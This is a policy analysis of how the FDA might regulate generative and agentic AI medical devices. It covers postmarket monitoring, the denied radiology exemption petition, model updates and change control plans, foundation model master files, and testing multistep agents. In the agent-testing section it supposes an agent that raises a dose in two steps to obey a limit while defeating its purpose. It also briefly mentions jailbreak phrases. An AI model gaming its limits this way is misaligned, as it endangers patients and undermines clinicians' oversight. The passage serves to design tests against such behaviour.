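The FDA already has a policy that allows something similar. Lenz points to its guidance on weighing benefits and risks for PMA and De Novo applications, under which postmarket data may let the agency authorize a device despite remaining questions about effectiveness. In her firm's experience, CDRH has been reluctant to do this. A count of decisions would be better evidence than the impression of one firm that represents companies. Lenz also says that if the agency accepted less evidence in exchange for monitoring of generative AI devices, it might do the same for other types of device.

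The policy Lenz describes addresses doubts about effectiveness, whereas the idea behind Question 18 covers the whole balance of benefit and risk. This difference matters less for a triage chatbot than for a wrinkle treatment. An ineffective wrinkle treatment mostly wastes money, but an ineffective triage chatbot can fail to recognize a heart attack, and the patient could die.

Follow-up studies have a mixed record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues, and Many Studies Are Ongoing* (2015) that the FDA had ordered 313 studies since 2007 as a condition of approving a device. Companies had finished 20% of them, 72% were still under way and 8% were inactive. Most of the unfinished studies were making adequate progress, so the common complaint that companies ignore these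 orders is too strong. Many of the studies follow implants for years and could not have finished sooner, but doctors were using the devices in the meantime.

Monitoring a chatbot should be quicker, since the sponsor doesn't have to recruit patients and the software records every conversation. The delays would come from having people grade the answers and find out what happened to the patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorized AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and they mostly involved products without reported clinical validation. Premarket review missed faults that appeared in use, as supporters of accepting less evidence in exchange for monitoring would expect, but more clinical testing might have caught some of them first.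 The study can't show whether it would have, because many AI devices reach the market without clinical validation and products differ in other ways. The figures also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

An older technology shows how long that can take. In the 1990s companies developed software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and the FDA gave the first product full premarket approval in 1998. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) recounts how clinics widely adopted the software before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. The comment describes a 2007 study that linked the software to more false positives and more women called back for further tests, without a clear reduction in deaths, and a large 2015 analysis that found it didn't improve cancer detection. Premarket approval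 hadn't prevented the problem, and outside researchers took nine to 17 years after approval to establish it.

### The radiology exemption petition

The FDA had considered a more radical version of the trade months before it published the discussion paper. On 22 October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading scans, petitioned the agency through the consultancy Rubrum Advising to let experienced manufacturers sell certain new radiology products without a 510(k).

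The request covered four types of software, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The software marks possible abnormalities on a scan, helps diagnose them, or moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. To qualify, a manufacturer would need an earlier clearance. For triage software, that clearance would have to be for the same type of device. For the other three types, a clearance for any of the three would be enough. A company that had cleared software for marking lung nodules could therefore have launched software for diagnosing breast cancer without FDA review.

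In return, manufacturers would have to follow a postmarket plan. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, describes new controls that would require active monitoring, transparency and training for users. The existing special controls and the duties to report injuries and handle complaints would remain, and manufacturers could still file a 510(k) if they preferred.

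Harrison.ai argued that US review was too burdensome for a technology that changes so fast. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's claim that manufacturers often bring only part of their product to the United States because they seek clearance for a few narrow tasks. The company blamed the review system for what it called a "demonstrable AI innovation gap" with other countries, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Harrison.ai had an obvious commercial interest, but its complaint isn't baseless, because hospitals can't benefit from functions that manufacturers leave out.

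More than 45 comments arrived by the deadline of 27 February 2026, and most opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which represents over 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, objected that the change would shift risk from developers to patients and clinicians. RSNA (2026) wrote that failures could be silent, appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses rather than obvious malfunctions. It also called the existing system for monitoring AI devices underdeveloped, so removing the premarket check would leave almost no independent check. RSNA's members use the software, and many of their practices report that AI models don't perform as expected on local patients.

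One of the FDA's usual criteria for an exemption is that users should be able to detect harmful changes in the device before they cause harm, or that the changes should not materially increase the risk. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that evaluates medical products, argued that routine testing couldn't satisfy the first part, because too many patients might be harmed before anyone identified the problem.

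The American College of Radiology focused on conditions for the FDA to impose if it granted the exemption. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* lists several, including limits on which manufacturers and devices could qualify and a way for the FDA to see directly how companies were complying. The College's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* also discusses accrediting radiology practices based on how they oversee AI at each site.

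The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before its deadline to respond. The law would have treated the petition as granted if the agency had not responded within 180 days of receiving it. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of postmarket monitoring. The agency also declined to let manufacturer-led plans replace its own review.

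Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* sets out the more detailed reasons in the 16-page reply. The FDA said an earlier clearance doesn't prove that a manufacturer is good at developing such software, or that it will use the same methods next time. The agency had looked at every device cleared under one of the product codes over several years. It had put all of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers had won authorization before. The holds are direct evidence that experienced companies submit tests that reviewers find inadequate, and under the petition nobody at the FDA would have seen those tests. They don't prove that any of the devices were dangerous, since the FDA may only have wanted a better account of the method.

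The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes. The FDA answered that a patient's true condition is often unknown until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. When software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the flag was right. Finally, the petition would have let manufacturers judge how risky their devices were and how much monitoring was enough, and it gave the FDA no way to evaluate their plans.

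### What the refusal means for Question 18

The FDA published its question less than five months later. The two positions are compatible, because the petition would have removed premarket review for qualifying products, while Question 18 is about how much uncertainty to accept at authorization. The FDA could still review the sponsor's tests and monitoring plan, and reject either. That review answers the objection about unreviewed plans and part of the objection about experience.

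It doesn't answer the objection about detection, which is probably more serious for generative AI. A suspicious mammogram leads to further tests, so the hospital eventually has a result to compare with the software's. With a chatbot's advice, as in the case of the swollen calf, there may be no such result, or people may not connect it with the chatbot. Radiologists are also trained to question what the software marks, but many chatbot users have no such training.

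The evidence from the holds is also a reason for caution about accepting less evidence before marketing. Developers have been testing radiology software for decades, yet reviewers still found problems in every application they examined. Sponsors of generative devices have much less experience, and the FDA is still asking how to test their products. This suggests that the FDA should keep its review of testing methods strict even if it accepts fewer cases.

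### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is also trying out a form of this trade through TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot announced in December 2025 that covers digital health devices but isn't specific to generative ones. TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays health care organizations for measured improvements in chronic conditions, such as lower blood pressure, instead of for each service.

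The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; more advanced heart, kidney and metabolic disease; muscle and joint conditions; and behavioral health. A chosen manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, while ACCESS patients use its device. In return, the manufacturer must collect and report data on how the device performs.

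TEMPO goes further than Question 18 because a device can reach patients before the FDA has authorized it. But it is also much more limited, since the FDA picks the companies and patients use the devices as part of organized care rather than downloading them on their own. Because the program measures patients' health, its data can include what happened to patients after a conversation, which reviewers of chatbot conversations usually can't see.

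People often join a blood pressure program after an unusually high reading, and their next readings tend to be lower whatever the device does. Without a comparison group, a manufacturer could mistake that drop for a benefit of the device. A few thousand patients per device would also be too few to rule out rare harms, so TEMPO is likely to provide better evidence on whether a coaching app helps with blood pressure than on whether a triage chatbot misses one heart attack in 10,000 conversations.

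### Conditions for a defensible trade

The FDA should accept less evidence before marketing only if the device's possible harm is limited. A device that advises on poison ivy is a reasonable candidate, but one that advises on chest pain is not, unless nurses check each conversation within minutes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA's expectations to reflect both a device's risk and its postmarket controls. Risk should be considered first, because good monitoring can limit how often a fatal error is repeated but can't undo the first one.

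Monitoring also has to detect errors quickly, and the disease limits how quickly it can. An insulin adviser's mistake may show up in a glucose reading within hours, but if an app wrongly reassures someone about a melanoma, the error may not be discovered for a year, however many conversations the sponsor reviews each month. Trading premarket evidence for monitoring is a poor fit for devices like the melanoma app, even if they only give information.

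The FDA could also limit the number of users at first. Suppose a device's true rate of severe errors is 0.5%, and clinicians check each of its first 1,000 conversations. They should find about five severe errors, and the chance of finding none is under 1%. If they find none, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and the sponsor could expand. If the same device had launched straight to 100,000 conversations a day, it would make about 500 severe errors on its first day. A limited launch is close to a prospective study in which the sponsor can charge for the product, so patients should get an explanation similar to the one trial participants get.

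An off-switch is only useful if the sponsor has agreed in advance when to use it. In the plan, the sponsor should set the error rate at which the device will be turned off, give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales, and specify where users will go instead. For the insulin app, the sponsor could turn off dose advice, keep the glucose log and connect users to a nurse.

The monitoring results should be public, including the bad ones, so that patients can see how much is still unknown about a device they are using. The National Center for Health Research asked for public performance summaries if the FDA exempted any radiology devices. RSNA wanted users as well as vendors to report problems directly to the agency, because a hospital may run several companies' AI tools at once and no single vendor can see how the tools affect one another.

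At present, a company can usually keep selling its device while its study runs late, so it loses little from the delay. Late results should have a consequence, and if the FDA has the legal power, it could set an expiry date on the authorization and renew it only once the company delivers the promised data.

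## Managing updates to the device and its foundation model

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same during use. However, a generative AI device can change without any action by its sponsor. A sponsor could also replace the model inside a device after collecting a year of monitoring data, and much of that data would then no longer describe the device in use.

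### What can change, and who changes it

According to Hall Render, the parts that may change include the model, the prompts, the retrieval strategy, the guardrails, the orchestration logic and the user interface. Guardrails are filters that block unsafe questions or answers. Orchestration logic determines when each part of the device runs and what information it receives. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

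| Part | A change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces it with a newer version | The device agrees more readily with patients who play down their symptoms |
| Prompt | The sponsor adds "answer in under 80 words" | Advice on when to call a doctor disappears from the end of answers |
| Retrieval | A hospital adds its new drug list | The device quotes an unapproved draft from the same folder |
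| Guardrails | The sponsor tightens a filter on overdoses | The device won't help a parent whose toddler has swallowed acetaminophen |
| Orchestration | The device stops waiting for slow records | It recommends an antibiotic before the patient's allergies have loaded |
| Interface | The "call a nurse" button moves below the answer | Fewer people with urgent symptoms press it |

The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. Adding those five words to the prompt could do more harm than switching to a new model.

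Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA distinguishes three sources of change: the sponsor's own updates or retraining, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by the foundation model's developer. The sponsor's own updates are the easiest to control, because the sponsor knows about them and can test them first.

If a model keeps learning from its users, no new release prompts the sponsor to test it. The sponsor could instead let a copy learn in the background, freeze the copy once a month, test it and release it only if it passes. The device in use would then be up to a month behind the learning copy, but the sponsor would know which version it had tested.

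Changes by the foundation model's supplier are the hardest to control, because the company responsible for the device doesn't make them. An update that improves the model for most of the supplier's customers, for instance by making it better at writing software, may also make it slightly worse at asking patients follow-up questions. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own.

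### From a written record to FDA authorization

The FDA is considering a range of controls for updates. At the lighter end, the sponsor would test a change, record the reason and the results in its quality management system, and release it. FDA inspectors could read the record later, but the agency would not review the change before its release. At the stricter end, the sponsor would have to wait for FDA authorization. In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes a sponsor may handle internally.

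The agency already makes this distinction for ordinary software. Under its 2017 guidance, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity or return a 510(k) device to its cleared specification usually only needs to be documented. A change usually needs a new 510(k) if it creates a new risk of significant harm or could significantly affect clinical performance. An engineer can often work out in advance which kind a change is. In a conventional dose calculator, for example, changing how the screen displays the date shouldn't affect the arithmetic. With a language model, the sponsor has to test a new prompt to measure its effect.

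The premarket results could serve as the baseline for that measurement. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying a modified device could be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities." If the scores did not fall, a written record of the change might be enough. If the device had become worse at recognizing emergencies, the FDA would have more reason to review the change first.

Using the original device as the baseline, rather than the previous version, limits how much performance can decline over successive updates. Suppose a device recognizes 95% of emergencies when the FDA authorizes it, and the sponsor may release any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last. After five updates, the device could recognize only 90% of emergencies even though every update had passed. If every version had to stay within one point of the original 95%, a second one-point drop would fail.

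Re-benchmarking is less useful for some parts of the device, such as the interface. Automated tests that send messages straight to the device won't show that patients no longer notice the nurse button, so an interface change may need a test with people. Better scores can also be misleading, because a new model that knows more about drugs might start suggesting doses, which would take the device outside its authorized use. Sponsors should therefore retest whether the device stays in scope even when an update looks like a pure improvement.

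AdvaMed's view that the existing quality rules are enough seems right for changes the sponsor makes itself. ISO 13485, the standard those rules incorporate, also calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether its component meets the buyer's requirements. But the standard doesn't oblige a model developer to sign such an agreement.

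### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could let a sponsor avoid a new submission for some of these changes. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The sponsor submits the plan with its application and must follow it once the FDA authorizes it.

According to FDA slides on generative AI devices, a device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A sponsor therefore can't get an unsafe or ineffective device authorized by promising to improve it later. This limits how much a PCCP could support the idea of accepting more uncertainty before marketing. For a device cleared through a 510(k), the changed version must also remain substantially equivalent to the predicate.

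The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific modifications the sponsor plans to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data the sponsor will use and the pass marks
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of how they affect one another

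Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* advises companies to identify foreseeable model updates now and match them to procedures for data, testing, labeling, cybersecurity and monitoring.

This works well for a narrow device. A company whose software measures how well the heart pumps on an ultrasound scan might plan to retrain it to work with two more brands of scanner. The plan could require the software to stay within a stated margin of experts' measurements on 300 new scans from each brand. If the update failed, the company wouldn't release it. It would be easy to tell whether a change fell within the plan.

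A sponsor that wants to replace its language model next year would have to describe a model that may not exist yet. Hall Render notes that changes to generative systems may be difficult to specify fully in advance. The new model may also have abilities the old one lacked. For example, if it can read photographs, a device that used to discuss wound care in text could start diagnosing infections from them.

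One solution is to specify the tests in more detail than the change. Innolitics told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that a PCCP was "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved." In software, test-driven development means writing the tests before the code. The idea is attractive because patients care how a device performs, not which model it runs on. But the tests cover only the failures somebody anticipated, and a new model may fail in ways the old one never did. A plan that described the change only as "any model that passes" would also be hard to reconcile with the FDA's request for specific modifications.

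A more defensible plan would limit the change as well as set the tests. It might allow only a successor model from the same supplier, with the same guardrails and only text as input and output. Clinicians would review the first few hundred conversations. Any change outside these limits would go to the FDA.

CTA, the consumer technology trade group, supported PCCPs in a letter it wrote before the discussion paper came out, but said existing approaches to device regulation would "likely require meaningful adaptation to address genAI's dynamic nature."

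*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use PCCPs, and called this a "missed opportunity". Many makers of imaging software may have planned no changes, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that the plans are badly designed. Sponsors of generative devices will need the plans more but will find them harder to write.

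The law also requires a competitor that cites a device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not a version the sponsor changed under a PCCP. If the supplier has since retired the original model, nobody can run the authorized version, and the competitor would have to rely on whatever test results are public.

### When a supplier retires a model version

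A hypothetical device talks to people recovering from a hip replacement and tells them whether a symptom needs a nurse's attention that day. It runs on a model rented from a supplier. On 1 March, the supplier announces that it will switch off the current version on 30 May, 90 days later, and recommends a newer one.

This change is easy to detect if someone at the sponsor reads the supplier's notices. A change to a safety filter would be harder to detect if the supplier kept the same version name. The nightly tests that Innolitics proposed in 2024 might detect it, depending on which cases they include. If a new filter blocks 5% of questions about opioid painkillers, a test with 60 such questions has a 95% chance of showing at least one refusal, while a test with 10 has a 40% chance.

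The sponsor then has to re-test the device with the new model. Suppose the old and new versions each miss ten of the 500 urgent cases in the premarket benchmark, but only four of the missed cases are the same. Their total scores are equal, yet the new version misses six emergencies that the old one caught. If five of those six patients were taking blood thinners, the sponsor has probably found a new fault that the total score didn't show.

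Some of these differences may be due to chance. The sponsor can check by running the old version again. If its results differ from its earlier ones on eight cases, 12 differences between the old and new versions are less surprising. The sponsor has to do this before 30 May, after which the old version will no longer be available.

The sponsor also needs to know how much worse the new version could be. When two versions have the same number of misses on the same cases, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their miss rates is roughly

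1.96 × √(number of disagreements) ÷ number of cases

The margin here is 1.96 × √12 ÷ 500, or about 1.4 percentage points. The new version's true miss rate could be 1.4 points higher than the old version's, which is a lot when the old version missed only 2%. To reduce the margin to one point, the sponsor would need about 920 urgent cases if the versions kept disagreeing at the same rate.

If the new version has no new faults and a PCCP covers the swap, the sponsor can release it and keep a record. If the problem with blood thinners is real, the sponsor could add a guardrail that refers every patient on those drugs to a nurse. It would then need to test the guardrail on new cases, because it designed the guardrail around the old ones.

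If no PCCP covers the swap and the change could significantly affect safety, the sponsor needs a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide on these within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the sponsor's answers to its questions. A sponsor that took three weeks to test the new model would probably not get a decision before the supplier retired the old one. Longer notice from the supplier would help as much as anything in the sponsor's own procedures.

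The sponsor therefore needs a fallback other than the old version. It could test the device with a second supplier's model in advance and keep that model ready. It could also switch to a fixed questionnaire about fever, bleeding, calf pain and breathlessness that refers anyone with a worrying answer to a nurse. The questionnaire would miss symptoms that a conversation might bring out, but the sponsor could test every path through it. Either fallback would be a version of the device, so the sponsor should include it in the original application.

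### Contracts, pinned versions and logs

Covington reports that the FDA wants feedback on how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to updates to other companies' models. Hall Render suggests that sponsors review their contracts for version control, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and contingency plans.

The most basic technical control is pinning, which means requesting one dated version of a model from the supplier instead of whichever is current. Innolitics advises sponsors to negotiate this now, along with notice of changes. Pinning prevents many unexpected changes, but only until the supplier retires the version. It may not cover the safety filters and other software that the supplier runs around the model, so the contract should specify what the supplier will hold constant. A pinned model also keeps its faults, and the sponsor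 will want a change quickly if researchers find a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety instructions.

A sponsor can avoid being forced to replace a retired model by running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. The sponsor would then have to maintain and secure the model itself, and might have to accept a less capable one.

Audit logs help after something has gone wrong. For each answer, the device should record the model version, the prompt version, the documents it retrieved and any guardrail that was triggered. Suppose a hip patient dies of a blood clot after the device told her to rest a swollen leg, and the device had changed twice that week. A good log would let the sponsor find out which version gave that advice and contact other patients who got similar advice from it. It would also help the sponsor work out whether the fault was still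 there.

Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" as these devices evolve. That could work for changes a sponsor makes, but a sponsor can report a supplier's change only if it is told about the change or detects it. A start-up with a few thousand patients will probably have to accept a large AI company's standard terms because it has little power to negotiate.

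The FDA could strengthen sponsors' position with suppliers. According to its slides, special controls for a generative AI device could include a performance monitoring plan. For some types of device, the agency might also require sponsors, as a special control, to get a supplier's agreement to give notice. Every sponsor of that type of device would then have to ask for the same term, and a supplier that refused would lose all of their business. The requirement would still bind only the sponsors, and a supplier might decide that their business wasn't worth keeping.

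### Foundation Model Device Master Files

The FDA is also considering a Foundation Model Device Master File, through which an AI model's supplier could give the agency confidential details about the model directly. The existing Device Master File program allows this for materials and components that other companies use in their devices. According to Innolitics, the FDA had already suggested the program in minutes from 2024 for a model used as a component of someone else's device.

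The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses and its known limitations. It could also include failure modes in health care, benchmark results for different groups of patients, and guardrails. The most useful items for managing updates would be the developer's commitments to give notice of changes and the availability of audit logs. Covington says developers might submit some of this through model cards, the summaries of a model's abilities and limits that many already publish.

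A sponsor would need the developer's permission to cite the file, normally in a letter that the sponsor includes with its application. FDA reviewers could then consult the file without showing it to the sponsor, so the developer wouldn't have to disclose its secrets to the sponsor. Sponsors that used the same model could all cite the same file.

Applied Clinical Trials notes that the file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each sponsor would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. As with benchmarking, results for the model alone can't show how the finished hip device will respond to a patient with a swollen leg.

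Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the system for drugs. She told MedTech Dive that a gel capsule maker may not want to share its ingredients or methods with the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs those details to assess a drug that uses its capsules.

If reviewers find a deficiency in a drug master file, they give the details only to the company that filed it and tell the drug's sponsor little more than the general subject. Under a similar system for AI models, a device sponsor could find its application on hold because of a problem it can neither see nor fix. A file about an AI model could also be out of date within months, whereas a manufacturer may make the same capsule for decades. The file would need a new entry for each version of the model, and sponsors would need to know which entry matched the version they used.

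AI developers are already considering drug master files. According to a post on LexBlog, a developer who wants to use the relevant type, Type V, should first send the FDA a letter of intent that lists the information the file will contain and explains why it couldn't go in an ordinary application. The post also warns that some information about these files is public, so a listing might show competitors that a developer is preparing to enter a new market, even if the technical contents stay secret.

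### Why a developer would file one

Master files would be voluntary, so their value would depend on whether companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft took part. The FDA, as quoted by Innolitics, recognizes that these companies may have "limited incentive to disclose", and it asks in Question 25 what would make the files useful.

A developer has several reasons not to participate. Device makers are probably a small share of its customers. A frank list of medical failure modes could become evidence in a lawsuit, since a court can sometimes demand documents that the FDA keeps confidential. Details of the training data could matter in copyright disputes. Promising six months' notice of changes would also make it harder to fix or replace a model quickly.

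Innolitics thinks a developer could use this kind of disclosure to stand out from rivals. It argued in 2024 that suppliers that publish summaries of their training data make it easier for customers to get devices cleared. One file could also save a developer from answering the same questions for dozens of sponsors. Developers may have already done some of the work, because since August 2025 European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a training-data summary and give technical documentation to companies that build on the models.

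Those benefits are modest unless citing a file makes a sponsor's review easier. The FDA could offer a clearer reward by letting sponsors write broader PCCPs if their supplier had filed firm commitments on notice and retirement. The maker of the hip device might then be able to move to a successor model without a new 510(k), and would have a reason to choose that supplier over one that had made no such commitments. The FDA would have to check that suppliers kept their commitments and withdraw the benefit if they didn't.

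A voluntary system would also tend to attract the developers with the least to hide, so reviewers might learn much more about well-documented models than about the ones that worried them most. If reviewers treated a missing file as a bad sign, filing would no longer be entirely voluntary.

The provider groups in Vaidya's article want the makers held responsible, but a device that uses another company's model has two makers, the device's sponsor and the model's developer. A master file would give the FDA some of what the developer knows but leave the sponsor responsible for the device, even if the developer omitted a serious failure from the file. The sponsor could ask for a contract that made the developer pay for such an omission, though a small sponsor would find that as hard to negotiate as a longer notice period.

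## Evaluating devices that act over several steps

The FDA calls devices that act over several steps agentic AI systems. Hall Render describes them as generative systems that can plan and carry out multistep tasks, use external tools or take a series of actions. A device that only answers questions may depend on no outside company except its model's supplier, but one that changes a prescription, orders a blood test and books a follow-up also depends on the software of the pharmacy, the laboratory and the hospital.

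Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA asks whether autonomous action over several steps, the use of external tools, and fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation or oversight of medical devices. Covington notes that the agency doesn't propose a separate framework for these systems. The FDA also uses agentic tools itself. It gave them to all its employees in December 2025, and its press release said they had built-in guidelines, "including human oversight", according to BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*.

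Many agentic products may not be devices. Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support as uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. An agentic function is more likely to be a device if it controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action.

An agent can cross that line in the middle of a task. Suppose a clinic's outreach agent phones patients to remind them about flu vaccines, and one mentions that her ankles are swollen. The agent is still scheduling if it offers her the next free appointment, but it is giving her medical advice if it decides that the swelling can wait two weeks.

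An error in a function that isn't regulated as a device, such as note-taking, can also carry over into one that is, such as dosing. The FDA's existing policy on products with several functions lets it consider how the unregulated functions affect the safety of the regulated ones. For an agent, that could mean examining most of the product.

### How errors add up

A hypothetical agent that manages a heart failure drug reads the patient's weight from a home scale, fetches her latest blood results, checks her other medicines and chooses a dose. It then writes the new prescription, cancels the old one, sends the order to the pharmacy, messages the patient, books a blood test and reads the result.

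If each of these ten steps works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten will work about 90% of the time (0.99^10). At least one step would fail for about one patient in ten.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps all work | 10 steps all work | 20 steps all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Independence is a strong assumption, but the ten-step figure can't be much worse without it. With a 1% failure rate at each step, at most 10% of tasks can contain a failure, however the failures are related. The true figure could be much better. If every step failed for the same 1% of patients, perhaps those with two conflicting records, 99% of tasks would still contain no failures.

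The calculation also leaves out error correction. If the agent detects and corrects 80% of its errors at each step, the ten-step success rate rises from 90% to 98%. But an agent that wrongly stops at 2% of correct steps would interrupt about 18% of ten-step tasks.

Some failures are also more serious than others. Failing to book the blood test is a nuisance if someone notices, but misreading a potassium result could lead to a dangerous dose even if the device performs every later step correctly.

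An agent that uses tools has to handle failures that a chatbot doesn't. The laboratory system might time out and return an empty list, which the agent could read as no abnormal results. The pharmacy might receive an order but fail to confirm it, so the agent sends it again and the patient gets two prescriptions. The standard way to prevent duplicates is to give each order a unique number so that the receiving system can reject a repeat. This works only if the pharmacy's software supports it, and the sponsor doesn't control that software.

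When people did these jobs, each handover was also an informal check. A nurse entering a doctor's order might ask why the dose had doubled. An agent that does the whole job removes these checks unless the sponsor adds them back.

### What the agentic test would cover

One of the ten benchmark elements in the FDA's paper applies only to agentic systems. According to Innolitics, it covers planning inside a "safety envelope", recognizing tool errors, and using human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

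A safety envelope is the set of limits within which the agent may work. A sponsor could test it with tasks that are easier to finish if the agent breaks a limit. Suppose the heart-failure agent may raise a dose by no more than 25 mg without approval, and the patient seems to need 50 mg more. The agent could raise the dose by 25 mg twice, an hour apart. This would obey the limit but defeat its purpose, so the tester has to examine the whole sequence of actions.

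The final result can also look right when the process was unsafe. An agent might choose the correct dose without checking the patient's kidney function. Skipping that check would do most patients no harm, and a test of the dose alone would not detect it.

To test how the agent handles tool errors, the sponsor can break the tools on purpose, such as by returning another patient's results, swapping the units or making the pharmacy connection fail halfway through an order. The agent should notice the error, stop or find a safe alternative, and tell someone which steps it had already completed. Reporting the completed steps matters because a half-finished task can be worse than one never started. For example, if the agent has canceled the old prescription but not sent the new one, the patient may run out of medicine.

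Checkpoints are harder to specify because an action can become irreversible with time. A clinic can withdraw a prescription until the patient takes the first pill, but it can't take back a clot-dissolving drug once the drug enters the vein. The sponsor would have to decide when each action needs review, then test whether the agent pauses at that point, shows the reviewer the information she needs, and does something safe if nobody responds. Waiting may itself be dangerous, for example when a request sent on Saturday night goes unanswered until Monday.

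Testing the whole task also takes fewer cases than testing each step separately. As with the 300 emergencies, 300 runs of the complete task without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1%. To reach the same conclusion by testing the ten steps separately, the sponsor would have to show that each fails less than 0.1% of the time, which takes about 3,000 cases per step without a failure. Separate tests are still useful for finding which step went wrong.

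Taking actions seems to be harder for models than looking things up. MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, gave models 300 tasks in a simulated electronic health record. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the tasks that only required finding information but 54% of those that required an action, such as placing an order. That model is several generations old, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

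### Whether approval by a clinician is a real safeguard

A checkpoint protects patients only if the reviewer sometimes rejects a request, but reviewers who have approved hundreds of sound requests have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) found that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms showing cancer into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where few scans show cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

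AI advice adds to the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. The trial in Pakistan found a similar weakness.

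Repetition also affects how clinicians respond to prompts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. These clinicians were ignoring reminders, whereas a clinician supervising an agent would be approving requests, but in both cases the busy person takes the option that makes the message go away.

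None of these studies tested clinicians who supervise agents, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain. Suppose a nurse reviews 200 proposed actions a day and 1% are wrong. If she misses 30% of the errors, as the radiologists did, about three wrong actions get through in a five-day week. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take her an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Fewer checkpoints may therefore be safer. The agent could book blood tests without asking and check with the nurse only about dose changes, so that she sees 20 requests instead of 200. She could also choose a dose from the patient's results before seeing the agent's choice, which would take longer but make it harder to approve that choice without thinking. If the sponsor plants errors to test her, as it could with radiologists, it should do so both in the first week, when everyone is careful, and after months of use.

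Where the checkpoint is placed matters as much as how carefully the reviewer reads. A doctor who sees only "increase to 50 mg, potassium normal" can't tell that the potassium result belongs to another patient. She needs the original result, with the patient's name and the date, not just the agent's summary.

### Agents in use and in development

Of the products the FDA has cleared, UpDoc's comes closest to being an agent. MedTech Dive describes the company as using agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits. According to Innolitics, clinicians supervise the cleared function. The function follows a fixed protocol, so the language model has much less room to make a bad plan.

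Some evidence supports this design. Before the current generation of language models, Sharif Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive, and colleagues tested a voice assistant that adjusted basal insulin using a protocol the clinician had set. In their randomized trial of 32 people with type 2 diabetes, published in 2023, patients with the assistant reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while most of those receiving standard care hadn't reached it by the end of the eight-week trial. The trial was far too small to detect rare dosing errors, and its results don't carry over to a system that makes its own plans.

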